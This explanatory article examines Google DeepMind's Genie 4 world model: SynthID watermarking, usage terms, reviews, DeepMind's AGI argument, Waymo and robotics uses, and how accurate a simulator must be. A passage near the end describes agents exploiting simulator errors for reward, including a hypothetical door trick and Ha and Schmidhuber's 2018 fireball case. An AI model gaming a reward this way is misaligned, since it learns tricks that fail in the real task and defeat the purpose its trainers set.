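Here *w*ᵢ is the pattern's value at a pixel, and *x*ᵢ is that pixel's brightness minus the picture's average. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one every pixel adds an extra 1 to the total, because its brightness changed in the direction of the pattern.

A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, so the watermark adds 921,600 to *S*. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, random variation moves *S* by about 50 × √921,600 = 48,000. The watermark's signal is 19 times as large. Even if video compression destroyed three quarters of the signal, the rest would be nearly five times the typical random variation.

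SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of this simple sum, but it also relies on many tiny changes that are detectable only in combination. The watermark can therefore survive some editing, though heavy enough editing can destroy it.

### What a SynthID result means

In May, Google suggested using Project Genie to explore the Fort Worth Stockyards as they might have looked in the 1920s, in a "B&W film" style. If somebody downloaded a recording of that world and posted it as archive footage, viewers would see only an old film unless they checked it with a SynthID detector, because the watermark is invisible. The detector can show that the recording came from Google's AI.

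A viewer can't tell from the result which saloons really existed, what the user typed, or whether the user had permission to show a person or a character. If the detector finds nothing, the footage may still be fake, since another company's model could have generated it or somebody could have damaged the watermark.

A positive result can mislead people too. If a photographer uses a Google AI tool to remove a lamppost from a real photo, the photo may carry SynthID even though nearly everything in it is authentic.

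Stanford's Starling Lab (2026) raised a similar concern about Genie 3 in February, using the example of a walkthrough of a generated Dust Bowl scene that someone reposts without context. The lab objected that Genie 3 worlds came with no C2PA manifest (a signed record of a file's origin and editing history) and no indication of which parts were source material and which were synthetic.

SynthID helps with the origin but not with that distinction. A manifest could record that the user started from a particular 1930s photograph, but it is easy to lose, because a screen recording creates a new file without it. The watermark is in the picture itself, so it is more likely to survive. The two would work well together, but DeepMind's list of safeguards for Genie 4 mentions only SynthID.

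Anyone who publishes a historical or realistic world can avoid much of the confusion by putting "AI-generated" in both the title and the video.

### Ownership, commercial use and training

Google's help page is clear about age and deletion, but leaves out most of what a professional user would want to know.

| Subject | Help page as of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age | Users must be 18 or over |
| Ownership of worlds and recordings | No information |
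| Commercial use | No information |
| Use of sessions for training | No information; a link to the Google Labs FAQ for questions about user data |
| Deleting data | "Delete Data" in the "More" menu |
| Exporting data | Email request to Google |

Anyone who plans to sell a recording should first read Google's general terms of service and the Labs FAQ. Google's permission would not be enough if the world contained somebody else's character. A filmmaker who gets a Mario lookalike past the filter still needs Nintendo's permission to sell the film.

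Creators may also find it hard to stop others from copying their worlds. US copyright law requires a human author, so a user who typed one sentence may have little claim to the video that Genie generated from it. Their claim to a drawing they made and uploaded is much stronger. Remixes complicate ownership because the final prompt may include text by several users and the agent.

Bellan reported in January that Google released the prototype partly to gather user feedback and training data. That is a good reason to keep private photos out of Project Genie until the terms are clear, though it doesn't establish what Google does with any particular session.

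Sessions could be useful for training because they pair video with the user's key presses, which DeepMind lacked when it trained the first Genie. But the video is the model's own output, so it would teach a new model little about how real objects behave. Google may learn more from the prompts and from the moments when users press a key repeatedly because the character isn't responding.

Users can delete their Project Genie data at any time. The help page doesn't say whether this also removes a world from the gallery, and other users may already have remixed it or downloaded a recording.

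## How reviewers, creators, the games industry and AI researchers responded

The most detailed critical reviews of Project Genie date from January and cover Genie 3. When Google previewed Genie 4 in October, it was mostly testers chosen by Google who could try it. Few subscribers have published independent reviews since the November opening.

### Reviews of the January prototype

In *Testing Google's Project Genie AI for Generating 3D Game Worlds*, Peters tried to recreate *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, and called the results "bad". The tool produced basic 3D environments with some interactive elements, but they lacked the polish of the real games.

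Nintendo's finished games are a harsh standard for something that a user makes in moments from a description, but they are also what a player would otherwise be playing. Some of what makes them good couldn't fit into the prototype's 60-second sessions. In *Metroid Prime*, for example, the player finds a tool in one place and uses it much later to get through a door somewhere else.

*Google's Project Genie*, a games site's review, was more positive about the idea, which it described as the dream of "instant level design" in a 60-second slice. But it made similar complaints about short loops, rough physics and art, and frequent "jank", gamers' slang for clumsy controls and visible glitches.

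Starling Lab reacted much more strongly to the same model. The lab's generated Dust Bowl scene felt spatially coherent for about the first thirty seconds, with consistent lighting and plausible period architecture, and the lab found the fidelity "high enough to be uncomfortable".

These verdicts are compatible because the reviewers wanted different things. The lab was worried about fake history, so a convincing picture was enough to alarm it. Peters also needed the world to be fun to play. A dusty street can look right for half a minute while nobody does anything in it, but a platform game has to put the character on the ledge the player aimed for.

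Genie 4's better pictures therefore fix only some of the games reviewers' complaints. A delay of up to half a second after a key press would still spoil most jumps.

In May, Jack Parker-Holder and Diego Rivas, two of the people behind Genie, compared the state of world models to that of language models in 2021 in a heise online interview, *Like 2021 with LLMs*. Parker-Holder also said that Genie is "more of a language model than a classic video model".

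The comparison to language models in 2021 is modest about what world models can do now, but it implies a bold prediction that they will soon be widely used. In 2021, language models could write fluent paragraphs, but they made frequent mistakes and most people had never used one. ChatGPT came out late the following year. The researchers would clearly benefit if world models became popular in the same way. The economics are less favorable, though, because a minute of generated world costs far more than a page of generated text.

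### Reactions to Genie 4 in October and November

First impressions of Genie 4 were good. Even Eric Hal Schwartz, in his skeptical TechRadar column *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, called it "an extraordinary piece of technology". Summarizing a report by The Decoder, gen-ai.news described Genie 4 as an early research model that still produced noticeable visual artifacts in longer sessions.

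The best-known worlds from early users were Ethan Mollick's, with a dragon and an otter, and Justine Moore's, a drive through a city. They showed that Genie 4 can produce a striking scene quickly and change it on request, but neither user was trying to make a finished work. Someone making a two-minute lesson or a playable puzzle will run into problems that someone who is only exploring won't, such as keeping a door locked or having a character remember what the user said.

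The closest things to critical testing from October are Tim Simmons's early-access video and the continuity errors that Hacker News users found in Google's own footage.

On Slashdot, a reader called toxonix asked what typing prompts during a simulation was useful for, and whether it was meant for entertainment, research or game prototyping. "It looks like a game, but it plays like an LLM?" is a good short description of Genie 4. The user asks for something, the system produces a plausible version of it, and the user asks again. Genie 4 has no score and no way to lose unless the user invents them.

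News coverage of the November opening mostly listed the new features. There are few reviews, probably because the opening was less than three weeks ago, Pro members are on a waitlist, and an Ultra subscription costs $200 a month. That leaves few accounts from subscribers, who are the first large group of users Google did not pick individually.

A subscriber could fill part of that gap by running the same ten prompts in Genie 3 and Genie 4 and publishing every session, including the dull ones. Unlike a collection of favorite clips, that would show how often Genie 4 is better.

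### Why an extra tower matters more in a game than in a film

Popular AI gave the example of someone who walks through a generated castle, turns a corner and comes back to find a tower that wasn't there before. This might be tolerable for a filmmaker exploring a shot, but it is a problem for a designer building a persistent game world.

The difference is partly how many attempts have to succeed. Suppose the extra tower appears in one session out of five. A filmmaker who needs a single clean take will get one in 1.25 attempts on average, and can throw the bad ones away. A game developer with 1,000 players can't choose which sessions they see, so about 200 of them will get a broken castle.

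A filmmaker also decides where the camera goes, so if the tower appears only when the camera turns back, they can plan a shot that never turns back. Players go wherever they like, and many will deliberately try to break the world.

Genie 4 is more realistic for planning a shot than for filming one, because 720p is a low resolution for a finished film but good enough for deciding where to put the camera. Game designers can similarly use it to make a quick sketch of a level. A designer can walk through a generated castle, decide that the courtyard is too large, and then build the real one in a game engine.

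Google DeepMind lists filmmaking, interactive learning, spatial design and playful exploration among the potential applications of Genie 4. The last item on the list is generating worlds where AI agents can learn new skills, a use DeepMind has had in mind since Genie 2.

### Google's argument about AGI

In *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Jackson (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system with human-level cognitive abilities. Definitions of "human-level" range from passing exams to doing any job a person can do.

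Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore endless lifelike worlds "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". It says training and testing agents in more lifelike environments brings them closer to use in the physical world.

The argument needs five premises:

1. AGI would have to cope with the diversity of the real world.
2. An agent gets better at this by practicing in many different environments.
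3. Practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and programmers can build only so many simulators by hand.
4. A world model can generate as many realistic environments as the agent needs.
5. What the agent learns in them carries over to the real world.

Rivas and colleagues stated the first premise when they launched Project Genie in January. The fourth appears in Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer's NeurIPS talk on Genie 3. In the abstract, they promise an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. The other three premises are implied.

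Whether the first premise holds depends on how AGI is defined. A system that can do any intellectual work at a desk might be possible without practice in a kitchen, but one that also has to repair a boiler in a house it has never seen needs experience of kitchens, cellars and boilers, or a substitute for that experience.

The second and third premises are the easiest to accept. A robot that has practiced in one warehouse may fail in another because the shelves are a different color. A robot still learning how people move could bump into them, so a simulated warehouse is a sensible place to start.

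The word "unlimited" is the weak part of the fourth premise. Genie 4 can generate any number of kitchens, but it learned what kitchens are like from its training data. If that data rarely showed a particular kind of gas valve, the model may draw the valve incorrectly in every kitchen, and an agent could learn the same mistake however many kitchens it practises in. The agent can also practise for only a minute or two at a time. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 "world model" that creates real-time interactive simulations*, a news report from August 2025, said the team acknowledged that a world should ideally stay consistent for hours.

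Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Jackson's article said that agents must train in simulations that follow the laws of physics. Genie 4 doesn't meet that standard, because it imitates how physical events look and has no physical laws built in. Google's argument depends on the weaker claim that a good imitation is enough.

### SIMA, Waymo and a robot that plays checkers

DeepMind's work on Genie has involved SIMA, its game-playing agent, since SIMA opened a blue door in a Genie 2 world. That demonstration showed that an agent trained elsewhere can recognize objects and follow instructions in a generated world. It supports the fourth premise because the world was realistic enough for the agent to act in.

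Testing the fifth premise requires a different experiment. Researchers would train one copy of an agent in generated worlds, leave another copy without this training, and test both in an environment that Genie did not generate. If the first copy did better, the practice carried over. DeepMind's page for Genie 4 mentions SIMA learning new skills under "Future applications", so DeepMind is presenting this as a prospect, not a result of the new model.

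The controls also restrict what an agent can learn. A live prompt can set a stove on fire, but an agent that can only walk, jump and turn the camera can't switch the stove off. It can learn to find the kitchen, but learning to cook would require a much richer set of actions.

According to *Genie (world model)*, an online encyclopedia article, the robotaxi company Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, created a modified version of Genie 3 in February 2026. It simulates situations that Waymo's cars rarely meet, such as a sudden tornado, an elephant or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo also made a smaller version that needs less computation.

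Waymo's use of the simulator to train its cars is better evidence than a demonstration. A company can't count on meeting an elephant on the road to test how its software reacts, and in a conventional simulator, somebody has to model and animate the elephant first.

But Waymo had to change Genie 3 for this. Its simulator also produces lidar data, the distance measurements a self-driving car makes with lasers, whereas an ordinary Genie 3 world has only a picture. *Genie (world model)* says that the Waymo version outputs lidar at four times the speed of Genie 3, which makes little sense as a comparison if Genie 3 outputs none. Waymo's choice is evidence that a world model can be a good starting point for a driving simulator, but not that the version subscribers use would work as one.

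DeepMind's own robotics experiment combines Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model than the one that plans events in Project Genie. Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and sends each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the simulation runs. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot plays checkers. DeepMind calls the combination "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

A caption such as "Pick up the red piece and move it one square forward" could lead to this sequence:

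1. Argon chooses the move and writes the caption.
2. Genie 4 generates frames in which the robot's hand closes on the piece, lifts it and puts it down.
3. The new frames show the board after the move.

Between the first two steps, a real robot's software has to calculate how far each joint should turn and how hard the fingers should press. If the fingers press too lightly, the piece slips, and if they come down in the wrong place, they push the neighboring piece off its square. Genie 4 can skip these calculations because it only has to draw a successful move.

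A caption doesn't teach the robot how to move its hand, so the demonstration is better evidence about planning than about movement. Argon could use it to practice choosing steps in a sensible order, and a person could check the plan before trying it on a machine.

Another of DeepMind's prompts shows the limitation more clearly. In it, a Universal Robots UR5, a real industrial arm, dispenses liquid from a pipette into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Pipetting liquid doesn't normally produce sparks, so a simulator for chemists shouldn't show them unless something in the setup would cause them. Genie 4 is meant to follow the prompt, which is useful to filmmakers but is something robotics researchers have to guard against.

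### Whether convincing worlds show understanding

TechRadar argued in its headline that creating convincing fake worlds "doesn't mean AI understands the real one". Schwartz complained that Google seems unable to announce an impressive AI achievement without bringing up AGI, and called himself "skeptical — or perhaps cynical" about the claim.

This objection doesn't strictly contradict the sentence Schwartz quoted from Google. Google said that agents could learn from exploring realistic environments, and pilots learn from flight simulators that don't understand anything about flying. The objection works better against what Google's researchers said about Genie 3. The abstract of Ball and Spencer's talk credited that model with "a rich understanding of the world" and mentioned water, lighting and natural ecosystems.

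Popular AI made the objection more precise by separating plausibility from accuracy. A watermelon that bursts believably in one clip doesn't prove that mass, force and momentum stay consistent over hundreds of variations. DeepMind's launch examples don't include a reproducible benchmark comparing Genie 4's predictions with measured results.

People are poor judges of this kind of accuracy. Few could say whether a piece of melon should land one meter away or two, so both look fine. The leaders of the Genie project, interviewed by Google for *Ask a Techspert*, also described good physical behavior in terms of whether it looked realistic. This test is reasonable for a game, but it misses errors people don't notice.

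The visible failures don't settle the question either. Popular AI pointed out that an extra castle doesn't prove Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space. A person may forget how many towers a castle had and still know that towers don't sprout from the ground. Similarly, people seemed to walk backward in some Genie 3 worlds, but the model must have learned a good deal about walking to get it right the rest of the time.

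"Understanding" may be too vague a word to settle the question. Training depends on whether the model correctly predicts what would happen if the agent did something else. A model trained on a thousand videos of glasses falling from tables can predict that a falling glass will usually break. A more useful model also predicts that the glass won't break if it lands on thick carpet, and that it won't fall if the agent first moves it away from the edge.

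### How accurate a simulator has to be

A simulator can be wrong about many things and still teach something useful, provided that it is right about whatever the task depends on.

| Task | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a film shot | What the camera sees during one take | Anything out of view |
| Training a car to notice an elephant | The animal's size, position and movement in every sensor | The texture of its skin |
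| Training a robot to find the kitchen | A layout that stays the same while the robot moves | The weight of the pans |
| Training a robot to use a pipette | Contact, force and the amount of liquid | The color of the walls |

Genie 4 looks most promising for the first two rows, though the second would need extra sensors like those in Waymo's version. The third is possible for short routes. The last row requires quantities that are barely visible in video, so a model trained to predict pictures and sound has little opportunity to learn them.

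One scene can contain both kinds of task. When Waymo simulates snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, the car has to recognize the snow and also brake on it. The braking distance is:

*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *v* is the car's speed and *a* is how quickly it can slow down. At 50 kilometers an hour (13.9 meters a second), a car that can slow by 7 meters per second every second on a dry road stops in about 14 meters. On packed snow, where it might slow by only 2, it needs about 48 meters. If a simulator drew perfect snow but let the car brake as if the road were dry, the car would learn to brake 34 meters too late.

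Engineers can avoid this by having a conventional program calculate how the car moves, using measured values for grip, while the world model generates what the cameras see. The world model then only has to be accurate about appearance, which is its strength.

Training an agent also demands more of the simulator than watching does, because the agent learns to do whatever earns a reward, including exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Suppose an agent has to get through a locked door. Finding the key works in 60 percent of sessions, but looking away and back works in 70 percent, because the model tends to generate the door unlocked the second time. The agent will learn to look away and back, which will never open a real locked door.

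Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in the 2018 paper that popularized the term "world model". They trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a shooting game, where it had to dodge fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the actual game. The researchers made the imitation more random, so the trick no longer worked reliably and the agent had to learn to dodge.

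Genie's unpredictability could help in the same way. If a door is unlocked in one session and locked in the next, the agent can't rely on either. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as snow that is never slippery enough, are more dangerous.

Google's claim covers testing agents as well as training them, and testing can tolerate larger errors. Suppose version A of a car's software avoids the elephant in 90 of 100 simulated runs and version B in 70, while on a test track with a dummy elephant the figures are 80 and 60. The simulator overestimated both versions by the same amount but still ranked them correctly. That is accurate enough for choosing between them, but not for telling the public how safe the car is.

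### Measuring the physics in a generated world

Popular AI suggested repeating the same collision under changed conditions. Developers with access to Genie 4 could do this with very simple scenes, because physics textbooks give the correct results.

An object falling from rest is the easiest case. It falls ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The distances between its positions at equal intervals, say every five frames, should therefore have the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. A model that made things fall at a constant speed would produce 1 : 1 : 1 : 1.

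The ratio is more useful than the speed because it doesn't depend on the height of the generated plinth. It also stays the same in slow motion, as long as the slowing is constant. That matters for DeepMind's watermelon because the prompt asks for droplets "in crisp slow motion", so stopwatch timings would be meaningless. The camera has to stay still and view the scene from the side.

Passing this test would be a fairly weak result, since falling objects are common in videos and the model may simply have learned what they look like. Collisions make it easier to change one condition at a time. On an air-hockey table, if a puck of mass *m*₁ moving at speed *v* hits a stationary puck of mass *m*₂ head-on and loses almost no energy, their speeds afterwards are:

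*v*₁ = *v*(*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

*v*₂ = 2*vm*₁ ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

If the pucks have equal mass, the first stops and the second leaves at the first's original speed. If the first is twice as heavy, it should continue at a third of its original speed, and the second should leave at four thirds of that speed. The pucks can look identical, with the second described in the prompt as hollow and half as heavy. A model that has only learned how air hockey usually looks will probably show the first puck stopping in both cases.

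At about $1 for ten seconds of Genie 4, the experiment's 300 collisions would cost roughly $300, though the daily quota means a developer on the lowest paid tier would need six days. Whoever runs it should decide beforehand what counts as a failed generation, such as a puck that vanishes, and report those runs too.

A good result with the pucks would make it more plausible that a robot could learn to push and slide things in a Genie world, but researchers would still need separate evidence for gripping and lifting. A bad result would be a serious problem for that kind of robot training but would hardly matter for training a car to recognize an elephant.
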